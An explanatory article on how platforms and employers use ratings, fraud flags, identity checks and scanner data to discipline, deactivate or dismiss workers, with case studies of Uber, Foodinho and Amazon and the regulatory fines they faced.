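# How performance data is used to discipline and dismiss workers

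## What data-driven discipline is and where it is used

Data-driven discipline is the use of recorded information about people's work to warn them, block their access to work or end their jobs. The records include customer ratings, counts of items packed or calls answered, location traces, log-in times and signs of possible fraud. Sometimes a manager reads the figures and decides, but sometimes software applies the penalty by itself and the worker finds out when a log-in fails. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies made the practice well known, but warehouses, call centres, shops and banks also use software to score ordinary employees.

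Data-driven discipline is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to do some or all of the work of assigning tasks and monitoring, evaluating or disciplining workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines it similarly, as software used "to fully or partially automate tasks traditionally carried out by human managers". The software need not contain any artificial intelligence. The definition covers both a program that ranks staff by speed but leaves every decision to a supervisor and one that blocks workers' accounts without human oversight.

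The heavier penalties are suspension, deactivation and dismissal. Platforms, which are companies that organise paid work through an app or website, use the first two. A suspension temporarily blocks a worker's account, often while the company checks something. A deactivation blocks it permanently, ending the worker's access to work on that platform. In a dismissal, an employer ends an employment contract. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, makes a similar distinction in the first international treaty on platform work. Its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lists the suspension or deactivation of an account separately from the termination of a person's "employment or engagement". In practice, a long suspension can affect a worker much as a deactivation does. A driver whose account is blocked for two months during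 a check loses two months' income. Some laws count a suspension as a deactivation.

### From the stopwatch to the app

Employers measured output long before they had software. Piece rates tie workers' income to the number of items they produce. In the late nineteenth century the American engineer Frederick Taylor began timing factory jobs with a stopwatch. He set a standard for each job and proposed a higher rate per piece for workers who met it and a lower one for those who fell short. Someone still had to be there to count the output and decide what to do about a slow worker. By the 1970s some manufacturers were directing work digitally, though mostly inside factories.

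Smartphones let companies use performance data to discipline workers they have never met. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, coined the term "algorithmic management" for the system that let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read driver forums and company material. Passengers rated the driver out of five stars after each trip. The app also tracked each driver's acceptance rate, the share of ride requests they accepted, and gave them about fifteen seconds to accept each request. Drivers with a low rating or acceptance rate could face a review or immediate deactivation. Officially, they were independent contractors with complete control over when and where they drove.

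A year later, Rosenblat and Hwang (2016) described automatically compiled ratings as a primary measure of drivers' employability at both companies. By then, Uber counted more than 450,000 drivers a month in 68 countries.

Scholars disagree about whether data-driven discipline is Frederick Taylor's scientific management with better instruments. The resemblance is clear in warehouses, where scanners time workers as stopwatches once did. It is weaker on ride-hailing apps, where customers do much of the judging. Their ratings are harder for an employer to check than recorded times, because a two-star rating may reflect the driving, the traffic, the fare or the passenger's mood.

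### Five steps from record to appeal

Most cases of data-driven discipline follow the same five steps, illustrated here with two invented workers. Nadia is an independent contractor who drives her own car for a ride-hailing platform. Owen is a warehouse employee who collects items for customers' orders and scans each one.

1. The company makes a record. A passenger gives Nadia two stars, and the app stores her route. Owen's scanner logs the time of every item he picks.
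2. Software turns the records into a score or a flag. Nadia's stars become an average over her recent trips. An unusual run of cancelled rides may raise a flag, an automatic signal of possible misconduct or poor performance. Owen's scans become a number of items per hour.
3. A rule attaches a sanction. It often works through a threshold, the score at which a warning, suspension or removal follows. Nadia's platform may deactivate drivers whose average falls below a set minimum. Owen's employer issues a warning for a week under target, and several warnings in a few months can lead to dismissal.
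4. A person may review the case. Owen's supervisor may remember that the conveyor stopped for two hours on Tuesday. Nadia has no supervisor, so the reviewer, if there is one, is a support agent who has never met her.
5. The company tells the worker, who may be able to appeal. Owen probably hears in a meeting. Nadia gets a message in the app, perhaps with a reason and a link to a form.

The order can change. A platform that suspects fraud may suspend Nadia before looking at the evidence, which protects its customers but can cost her the week's earnings when she has done nothing wrong. Companies also differ in which steps they automate. Many use software for the record and the score but leave the sanction to a manager. A decision with serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement is usually called an automated decision.

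Human review is meaningful only when a person examines the case with the evidence, time and authority to overrule the software. Someone who confirms two hundred deactivations an hour does not provide it. The issue has become expensive for platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) mentions an €825 million Dutch fine on Uber in August 2026 for removing drivers through automated systems.

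Mistakes can enter at any step, and later steps tend not to correct an early one. If a passenger invents a complaint about Nadia, the software may do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a misleading score. A mistake can also enter after accurate data is collected, as when Owen's scans are all correct but his target doesn't account for the heavy goods in his aisle. A false positive is a worker whom the system flags or punishes for something they did not do, or for poor results that were due to chance.

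### Employees, contractors and the reason for removal

A worker's legal status determines how much of the fourth and fifth steps they can insist on. As an employee, Owen can in many countries challenge a dismissal as unfair before a court or tribunal, often only after a minimum period of service, and his employer then has to defend its reasons. Nadia can usually rely only on the platform's terms of service, which the platform wrote and can change, and on general laws such as those on discrimination and personal data. If the terms allow deactivation for a low rating, she may have no legal basis for complaining that the ratings were unfair.

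Like Nadia, most platform workers are self-employed. The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* puts the share at 93% in the Union. The Council estimates that about 19% of those, some five million people, are probably misclassified, because the platform directs their work much as an employer would. Workers and platforms therefore often dispute employment status first. If a court decides that Nadia was really an employee, her deactivation may count as a dismissal, with the legal protections that apply to one. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, makes it easier for workers to win that argument.

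Being an employee does not guarantee protection, however. In most of the United States, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any lawful reason or for no reason. Under the alternative, just cause, an employer may dismiss a worker only for a proven and sufficient reason, after a fair process. American union contracts commonly include a just-cause rule, and dismissal law in many other countries is closer to just cause than to at-will employment.

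Suppose that Owen's scanner fails to register one item in ten, and his employer dismisses him for being slow. Under at-will employment, the scanner's fault gives him no claim by itself. He would have to show that the real reason was an unlawful one, such as his race or his part in organising a union. Under just cause, the employer would have to show that the count was right, that Owen knew the target and had a chance to explain himself, and that the shortfall deserved dismissal rather than a milder penalty. An American picker without a union contract may therefore be little better placed than Nadia.

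A legislature can also extend just-cause protection to contractors. The ILO convention covers platform workers whatever their status, but it requires governments to prohibit removals only on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. That prohibition doesn't cover a deactivation that is merely mistaken, though the worker can ask for an explanation and a review.

### How widespread the tools are

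The best international figures on employers come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about fifteen kinds of software, grouped by whether they instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports the following shares of managers whose firms provide at least one tool.

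| | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Tools that punish are rarer than these totals suggest. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported software to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for software to reward good performance. The American share for sanctions is probably well above that average, because more than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools, while European firms, by the OECD's count, most often had three to five. The gap between American firms and the others is especially wide for intrusive monitoring. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory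 committee to the OECD, highlights the monitoring of conversations and messages, which 55% of American firms do, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan.

About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information and got it faster. Yet nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one worry about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision went wrong, while 27% said they could not follow the software's logic and the same share saw too little protection for workers' health. The first two worries matter directly for discipline, because a manager who cannot follow a score will struggle to overrule it or explain it to the worker concerned.

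The OECD's definition includes software that merely collects data about workers, and it counts a firm as a user even if the tool affects only a few of its staff. Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. Digital systems recorded the working hours of 37% of workers. Far fewer faced automatic evaluation. 12% said that software ranked them against colleagues, and 7% said that it could cancel or suspend their shifts if their score fell too low. This last figure is the survey's closest measure of automated discipline, and it ranges from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. Some workers may not know that they are scored, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. The Joint Research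 Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a short brief on the same survey, places automatic evaluation mainly in finance, wholesale and retail, hotels and restaurants, and information technology.

The figure of 43 million platform workers in the EU is best read as a high estimate. The Council of the EU put the number at 28.3 million in 2022 and forecast 43 million by 2025. By December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli were giving 43 million as the current number of people who work through apps. In the telephone survey, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that only 2.9% of workers had received any income from a platform in the previous twelve months, which would mean roughly six million people, or perhaps nine million if the percentage applies to everyone of working age. They also note that earlier surveys, which relied on online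 panels of volunteers, tended to overstate occasional platform work, which may explain part of the difference.

Only about one in five people who earn money through platforms do so as their main job. For the rest, deactivation takes away a second income, though they may still rely on it to pay the rent. People who do platform work from home are also intensely monitored. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) cites a survey by two EU agencies in which three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

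People in Nadia's position and people in Owen's are mostly separate groups. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues looked at European workers whose regular jobs combine digital monitoring with algorithmic management, and could classify only 2.7% of them as platform workers.

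## How platforms turn ratings, fraud flags and identity checks into deactivation

A driver like Nadia can lose her account because passengers rate her poorly, software flags her trips as possible fraud or her selfie doesn't match a stored photo. A complaint, a background check or an expired licence can have the same result. A rating usually falls over many trips, and the platform warns the driver when it is getting low, whereas a fraud flag or a failed selfie can block an account at once.

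### Ratings

Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy*, whose state provisions took effect in June 2025, defines a US driver's rating as the average of the last 500 ratings from riders. Each new rating replaces the oldest one, so a bad month eventually stops affecting the average. A driver with fewer than 500 ratings gets the average of all of them, according to Uber's *Deactivation policy* for Puerto Rico.

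One bad rating hardly affects an established driver whose average covers the last 500 ratings. Replacing a five-star rating with a one-star rating lowers that average by 4/500, or 0.008, so a driver at 4.80 would need 38 such replacements to fall below 4.50. New drivers have much less protection, because each rating counts for more. A driver with 17 five-star ratings and three one-star ratings already averages 4.40. The 500-rating window also slows recovery. A driver at 4.45 needs 25 more stars in total to return to 4.50, which takes about 46 five-star ratings in a row if the ratings they replace are typical of the rest.

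Drivers risk deactivation when their average rating nears the minimum for their city. Uber sets a separate minimum for each city because, it says, people in different places rate differently. In slides for Minnesota, Uber (2023) gave a minimum of 4.5 for Minneapolis and St Paul. The Colorado policy gives no number. Documents leaked in 2015 and cited by The Points Guy gave 4.6 as the point at which Uber would consider removing a driver. For Brazil, Uber's *Understanding why drivers may lose access to their account* lists an average below that of the city's other drivers as a ground for losing access. Read literally, that would cover a large share of drivers at any moment, so the threshold Uber uses is presumably lower.

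A minimum average rating of 4.5 out of 5 leaves drivers little room for ratings below five stars. Many passengers would consider four stars a good rating, but a driver who receives only fours and fives falls below the minimum if more than half are fours.

Uber warns drivers when their rating approaches the minimum and may give them advice. Drivers who fall below the minimum can lose access to all or part of the platform, and some can return to passenger trips by taking a course. In Colorado, Uber defines deactivation as a loss of access for at least three consecutive days, so it may be temporary.

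Uber tries to remove ratings that have little to do with the driver. It drops a low rating when the rider's reason is the price, the traffic or something else outside the driver's control, and it excludes riders whose ratings are overly negative or biased. But the filter has no evidence to use when a passenger who is angry about the fare leaves two stars without a comment. Mild prejudice spread over many riders is also harder to detect than one rider who gives every driver a low rating.

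Uber seems to rarely deactivate drivers for low ratings alone. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber denies the Dutch regulator's finding that software made some of those decisions by itself.

### Fraud flags

Fraud detection compares what a worker did with what the platform expected. The inputs include the route, cancellations, details of the phone and account, and the times of acceptance, pick-up and delivery. Uber's Colorado policy defines one kind of delivery fraud as a pattern of frequent delays, which the company measures against GPS estimates and how long other deliveries take in the same city. Couriers may decline any offer, but Uber treats it as fraud if they accept deliveries and then cancel an unusually high number of them.

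Most of these definitions depend on intent, which cannot be seen directly in the records. The same pattern can have an innocent cause, as in these examples.

| Suspected fraud | What the records show | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthening a trip to raise the fare | A longer route than the app predicted | A closed road, or a passenger who asked for another route |
| Accepting trips without intending to complete them | Many cancellations after acceptance | Long waits at restaurants, or a breakdown |
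| Delaying the "delivered" tap | A courier still at the address well after the expected handover | No phone signal, or a customer slow to answer the door |
| Sharing an account | A selfie that does not match the profile | Poor light, or an old profile photo |

Platforms rarely publish their exact rules, because fraudsters would read them too. Some are public because Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, had to explain them to the country's data protection authority. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records that Foodinho looked for two accounts in one person's name working simultaneously in different cities, and inferred that the owner had given one to somebody else. It also looked for couriers who had accounts in several cities and had already had at least one closed for fraud. To catch bots that book shifts automatically, it searched for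 people who booked shifts for different days less than a second apart. Because this behaviour is fairly hard to explain innocently, these rules are much less likely to catch innocent couriers than a rule about slow deliveries, which could catch someone who was stuck in traffic.

Platforms usually suspend drivers first and investigate afterwards, because a real fraudster could keep collecting fares during an investigation. Uber told Minnesota that drivers under investigation may lose access until the inquiry ends. They then either return to work or lose the account permanently. Uber said its European suspensions for suspected detours and uncompleted trips were usually brief, and told Sterling that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review.

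Foodinho suspended the courier and sent an email about possible fraud, giving them six days to answer. Its operations staff assessed any reply and either restored the account or sent a termination letter. If the courier did not reply, Foodinho sent the letter anyway, so a courier who missed the email could lose the account based on the original suspicion.

A suspension or removal for fraud can last much longer than the checks seem to require. Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* retells the press account of Steve McDougall, a Massachusetts courier whom Uber Eats removed for "fraudulent activity" without further explanation. His income in a good week fell from $900 to $500. He won his account back after several months, although an Uber spokesperson claimed the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days.

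Similar complaints come from India, where platforms use location tracking and selfies to prevent fraud. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people with a stake in Indian platform work. Some of those 21 described deactivations without due process. The workers objected to penalties for things they could not control, such as traffic. The sample is too small to show how common either problem is.

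### Identity checks

Platforms use face checks to detect people working on someone else's account. A person who could not pass a background check may borrow or rent the account of someone who did, and the customer then gets an unscreened driver.

The app asks the worker for a selfie, sometimes at random. Face-matching software converts the selfie and a stored photo into lists of numbers that describe the faces, and accepts the selfie if the similarity between the lists passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine account holders. Some systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. The software may also test whether a live person is in front of the camera, because an impostor could hold up a photograph.

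Foodinho bought its identity-check system from the American company Jumio. Couriers first scanned an identity document and took a selfie. The software compared the two faces, checked the document against the account details and kept the selfie as a reference. Later the app asked for new selfies at random moments. Couriers who failed or ignored a check kept the shifts they had already booked but could not book more until they passed. Refusing a check could also lead to deactivation.

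Some face checks failed because bugs closed the app partway through. Foodinho's servers recorded each closure as a failed attempt, which could block couriers who had done nothing wrong. The company stopped the checks in July 2022. It began testing them again in February 2023 on about 3% of active couriers, expanded the test to a third of active couriers by mid-March, and was using the system throughout Italy by September.

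Uber requires its drivers' live photos to match their profile photos. Its list of common mistakes includes a photo of a photo, bad lighting, and a profile picture that no longer looks like the driver. The last two can happen to an honest driver. Keegan Lee lost his account at the delivery platform DoorDash after failing a face check, according to Burcea. His weekly earnings fell from $350 to $225, and he borrowed money for budget hotels before moving in with his father. DoorDash took three months to approve his appeal.

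Even an accurate identity check catches only some account lending because, as Garante Privacy pointed out, a courier can pass it and then hand the phone to someone else. Foodinho conceded that the checks alone could not stop account lending but called them an effective deterrent.

### Complaints, background checks and documents

A customer's complaint can put an account at risk even if the driver's average rating is excellent. Amie Campbell, a Lyft driver, lost access after a passenger reported her for using her phone at the wheel. Burcea recounts that the company's representative did not tell Campbell when or how she had used it. Campbell said she always kept the phone in a dashboard holder, and she suspected that the passenger wanted an $8 refund. Lyft's spokeswoman said the company investigates safety reports by corresponding with both sides and reviewing route data, timing, third-party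 statements and police reports.

Uber tries to identify customers who make false complaints to get refunds, so that it can disregard their allegations. If riders complain about dangerous driving, Uber may check data from the phone's motion sensors for signs that the driver drives safely. It says it never uses sensor data to open a case. Other complaints are harder to rebut. A passenger may smell alcohol left by an earlier passenger and think the driver is drunk, and the law can require Uber to block the driver's account while it investigates. A driver at risk of permanent removal for drug-impaired driving can take a drug test at Uber's expense.

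According to Uber, drivers most often lose access because of an expired document or an issue with a background check. Uber regularly repeats its checks of criminal and driving records, so a driver who passed on joining can fail later. A driver may fail because of several traffic violations or accidents within three years, or because of a serious criminal charge that is still pending. Depending on local rules, the check can go back to the driver's eighteenth birthday.

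Drivers can also be accused of fraud over how they submit their paperwork. Uber warns drivers, under the heading of fraudulent documents, not to submit scans, photocopies or phone screenshots in place of originals. A driver who scans a valid licence has probably misunderstood the instructions, but Uber lists that mistake in the same category as submitting a forged licence.

Deactivation on one platform can also affect a driver's access to others. Uber and other participating platforms share information, through the screening firm HireRight, about people they have deactivated for the most serious safety incidents, such as sexual assault. Uber describes these incidents as very rare, but a driver wrongly found responsible for one could lose access to several platforms.

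### Losing work while keeping the account

A platform can also cut a worker's income without deactivating the account, by sending fewer offers or showing the worker lower in search results. This matters most on marketplaces where clients choose from a list. On the freelance site Upwork, a worker's Job Success Score affects their search ranking and their chances of landing projects. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers who stay on such sites for months while their invitations dwindle. A low score can also persist because a freelancer with few jobs has few chances to earn better reviews.

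Wang cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that ranking systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers and sometimes threatened their livelihoods. These workers' accounts stayed active, so they received no deactivation notice.

The effect is difficult to prove in an individual case. An empty calendar may reflect weak demand, a high price, a change to the worker's profile or a change in the ranking, but the worker sees only the lack of bookings. Wang suggests that a reviewer would need dated records of ranking changes and of the work available at the time to separate these causes. Existing surveys do not establish the effect either. Two EU agencies surveyed 3,830 platform workers in 15 countries and found that 43% faced a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. However, the survey used a convenience sample and did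 not measure how a change in rank affects income.

### Foodinho's rider score

Foodinho combined most of these methods in one system, which is unusually well documented because the Italian authority investigated it twice. Couriers book delivery shifts in advance through the app, and an "excellence score" determines who can book first. The authority inspected the company in July 2019 and published its findings in *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (Garante Privacy, 2021). It investigated again between December 2022 and July 2023, by which time the formula for the score had changed.

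| Input | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Missed shifts | no separate weight | 5% |
| "Platform productivity" | 35% | none |
| Shops' and restaurants' ratings | 5% | none |

In 2019 every rider started with a default score. After 50 orders, the software began calculating a personal score from the latest 50. Customers gave a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs down counted only if the reason was an unprofessional courier or badly transported goods, so complaints about slow delivery did not affect the score. To earn the points for high-demand hours, riders had to choose at least five such shifts in seven days, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*.

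By 2023 the score covered the last 28 days on which the rider had used the platform, with more weight on recent days. Each input ran from 0 to 5, and the weights varied by city. High-demand hours were usually Saturday and Sunday evenings. A Florence rider who never worked those evenings but had top marks for everything else would have a weighted total of (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.33) × 5, or 4.15 out of 5.

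Foodinho then rescaled the results against the other riders in the city. It gave the lowest result a 0 and the highest a 5, and spread the rest between them:

rescaled score = 5 × (rider's result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

If results in a city ranged from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.6 would get a score of 3.0, and a rider with 4 would get zero. Someone always came last, however well everyone worked, and a rider's score could fall just because colleagues improved.

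Riders with high scores chose their shifts first when booking opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays. Foodinho's own data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, and riders with low scores could not book them, although the company argued that riders were free to decide whether and when to work. In 2019 it had told inspectors that it kept some places for a later round open to everyone, to avoid penalising newcomers too much.

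The software imposed other penalties automatically. It disconnected riders from a shift if they failed to check in, left the delivery area, turned off location tracking or lost their connection. Foodinho pointed out that these riders lost only the shift and kept their accounts. The software also instantly blocked whole accounts for reasons that included an expired document, too much customers' cash that the rider had not yet paid in, an accident at work and a €5,000 earnings limit. The rider then had to fix the problem, for example by paying in the cash or registering for VAT, and staff had to approve any documents before the account reopened.

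In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts and imposed 53,861 blocks. That year 36,545 riders delivered at least one order, so there were more blocks than active riders. Many of the blocks may have been short and justified. The totals do not show how long riders waited or how often the company was wrong.

Foodinho also penalised riders for giving back orders. Italian law bars platforms from excluding delivery riders or reducing their work because they turn down jobs. The company said it never deactivated anyone for that reason, but Garante Privacy found "reassignments" among the reasons staff had recorded for disconnecting riders. According to training slides, riders who gave back every order in a shift also lost their guaranteed place in it. Foodinho said this protected the service and denied that it reduced riders' work.

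In its first decision, the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The company had 19,000 riders at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Italian Data Protection Watchdog Fines Foodinho Over Gig Algorithms*. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* describes the decision as the first of its kind on the algorithmic management of gig workers. The authority objected to the score mainly because Foodinho let software make important decisions about riders without adequate safeguards, such as a way to contest them before a person. A Milan court annulled the order in April 2022. The court thought it had no power to change the amount of the fine, according to the Italian legal commentary *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment in September 2023, and the order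 became final when Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho rider, had a fatal road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The company's system then sent his account a standard deactivation message. Foodinho said an employee had closed the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and that the message went out automatically by mistake. The system required a reason for every closure but had no option for a death, so the employee had chosen "other".

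In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The authority found that Foodinho still scored riders, assigned orders, blocked accounts and carried out some deactivations automatically, without proper safeguards. It also faulted the company for tracking riders outside working hours. Until August 2023 the app tracked their location even when it was closed, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

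In February 2024, before the decision, Foodinho deleted "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from its list of possible reasons for a block or deactivation, and it proposed to stop rescaling scores against other riders. The authority considered these changes limited. It banned the face checks, for which it found no basis in Italian law, and ordered Foodinho to give riders a way to reach a person and contest automated decisions. It also required that staff be able to disregard the software's output. It gave the company 60 days to start checking whether its algorithms produced accurate results, and a further 90 days to finish.

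## How employers turn output and activity records into warnings and dismissal

Warehouse employers get most of their performance data from barcode scanners. The scans that track stock also show how fast each picker works, and the employer can compare that speed with a target or with co-workers' speeds. Cameras in delivery vans and tracking software on office computers produce similar records. The most detailed evidence is about Amazon. US Senate staff, a French regulator and academic researchers have all investigated its warehouses.

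### From scans to a rate

A shift at an Amazon warehouse begins when a worker scans the barcode on their badge. From then on, the software links every scan to that person. Items, shelves, containers and workstations all have barcodes, so each scan records what the worker handled, where and when. Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe this system from the workers' side in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*. They followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states.

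The software uses the time stamps to count a worker's scans per hour, which gives the worker's rate, and to measure the gaps between scans. Amazon calls the time between scans "takt time", a manufacturing term for the pace that meets customer demand. A target of 300 items an hour allows 12 seconds per item. Someone who stops for six minutes falls 30 items behind and has to pick 330 in the next hour to catch up.

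Expected rates vary with the job, the building and the season. In the online discussions, workers put the standard for new pickers at just over 200 items an hour and the peak-season standard at 420. Workers gave similar figures to the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, whose majority staff published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses in 2024. One picker reported an expected rate of 450 items an hour. Three people who packed small parcels with a heat-sealing machine reported 600 an hour, or one parcel every six seconds.

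In a count of scans, a chocolate bar and a popcorn machine are one item each. One picker told Cheon and Erickson that she picked large quantities of chocolate bars first, which raised her rate enough to leave time for the heavy goods. Workers who cannot choose their items cannot make up time this way.

The scanner also doesn't record work that involves no scanning, such as restocking workstations or training new staff. The worker or a manager has to enter a code for these tasks by hand. Without the code, a trainer who spent the morning teaching looks the same in the records as someone who did nothing.

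### Owen's Tuesday in numbers

Suppose Owen works a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, and his target is 300 items an hour. One Tuesday the conveyor stops for two hours, and he picks 2,135 items. The software divides this by nine working hours and gets 237 an hour, or 79% of the target. If his supervisor records the stoppage, the software divides by seven hours instead and gets 305, which meets the target.

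His idle time depends on the supervisor too. Apart from his scheduled breaks, Owen's scans show four long gaps.

| Cause of the gap | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Conveyor stopped | 120 |
| Exchanging a faulty scanner | 14 |
| Going to the toilet | 12 |
| Talking to his supervisor | 9 |
| Total | 155 |

If 30 minutes of unexplained idle time brings a written warning, excusing the stoppage isn't enough for Owen, because his other gaps total 35 minutes. He avoids the warning if the supervisor also excuses the 9 minutes they spent talking to him, which leaves 26.

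An Amazon spreadsheet that the Senate HELP Committee obtained records the case of a worker who had 48 minutes of idle time one morning in December 2023 and explained that they had gone to the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a first written warning for the other 34, apparently counting the time in the toilet itself as idle.

Workers can explain a gap only if they remember the reason for it, and a manager may not discuss it with them until days later. In two cases in the same spreadsheet, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. One worker told the committee that she carried a notebook to record her time in case anyone questioned it.

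Managers can also change the record. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that the system had wrongly recorded an hour-long break. The managers believed the worker, who attributed this to having a decent relationship with them and thought others might have had trouble. Another said some managers hid hours in the system to improve their own productivity figures. Both accounts come from workers, and 16 interviews cannot show how often this happens.

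### From Baltimore to Amazon's current rules

The best-known figures on productivity dismissals come from one Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system* (Lecher, 2019), published by The Verge, reports on a letter that a lawyer representing Amazon sent to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about union rights, after a dismissed worker complained. The warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of its workforce according to CBS News.

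The documents also described a system that generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon later disowned that description and said its outside lawyer had got it wrong, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. The dispute is about who made the decisions and does not affect the number of dismissals.

Amazon has since given a much lower figure for the whole company, stating that fewer than 1% of terminations in 2019 were for idle time or missed rates, according to ELInfoNet's *Internal documents show Amazon's dystopian system for tracking workers*, a repost of an investigation by the news site Motherboard. The two percentages are hard to compare because Amazon's is a share of all terminations, while the Baltimore figure is a share of one building's workforce in an earlier period. A company with very high staff turnover could dismiss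 many people for low productivity and still report a small share of terminations.

In 2021 Dave Clark, who then ran Amazon's consumer business, told US staff in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* that Amazon would average "time off task", its measure of idle time, over a longer period. He said the measure was mainly for finding problems with equipment and processes, and only secondarily for identifying underperforming employees. The definition has also become more lenient. In 2020 Amazon started counting once a gap between scans reached five minutes. By 2024 it was telling the Senate committee that "unknown idle time" required a total of at least 30 minutes logged off the workstation software without a valid reason or inactive while logged in. Time off task required more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift.

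Amazon judges workers' speed by comparing them with one another. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg Law, "we don't have fixed quotas" (*Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws*, 2024). That September, Amazon's lawyers told the Senate committee that the company compares eligible workers each week with others who do the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. The system covers entry-level staff who have worked at least 160 hours at Amazon and at least five hours that week in an eligible job. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon described the dismissal rate as very low.

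Many workers nevertheless experience the system as a quota. During a tour of a Maryland warehouse, Senate committee staff saw a whiteboard listing the expected rate for each job. In at least several buildings, low-level managers had to question the slowest workers every shift, and software prompted the managers to ask whether the worker knew the day's goal. Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions as a false narrative, though in its rebuttal it mainly defends its injury record.

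Relaxing one rule may not reduce discipline overall. Amazon paused penalties for speed and quality in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and an internal team then noticed that managers were writing up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pandemic disrupted attendance, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, it is risky to judge a policy change by productivity warnings alone.

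Attendance records can also put jobs at risk by mistake. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, reported that Amazon's system for handling personal leave jammed during the pandemic. The system sent many workers job-abandonment notices, and staff had to rush to save those workers' jobs.

### The French fine

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023. As CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains, the authority accepted that a business with such tight delivery times could use scanners to manage its work. It objected to three of the measures that Amazon derived from them:

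- The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator signalled an error when a worker put away an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one, because very fast scanning suggests carelessness.
- "Idle time" recorded any period of ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer may process some data for its legitimate interests unless workers' rights outweigh those interests. The CNIL decided that these indicators went too far, partly because workers might have to justify even a very short interruption. It also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed data for 31 days, because it thought weekly totals would be enough to assess and train staff. Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators through the scanners, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance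 exists under the GDPR*.

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the fast-scan alert helped to find misplaced stock and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. It also found that the idle-time alert began only after ten consecutive minutes and did not apply to statutory breaks. The court read the latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as a check on the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, confirms that the court found the indicators no more intrusive than Amazon's interests required.

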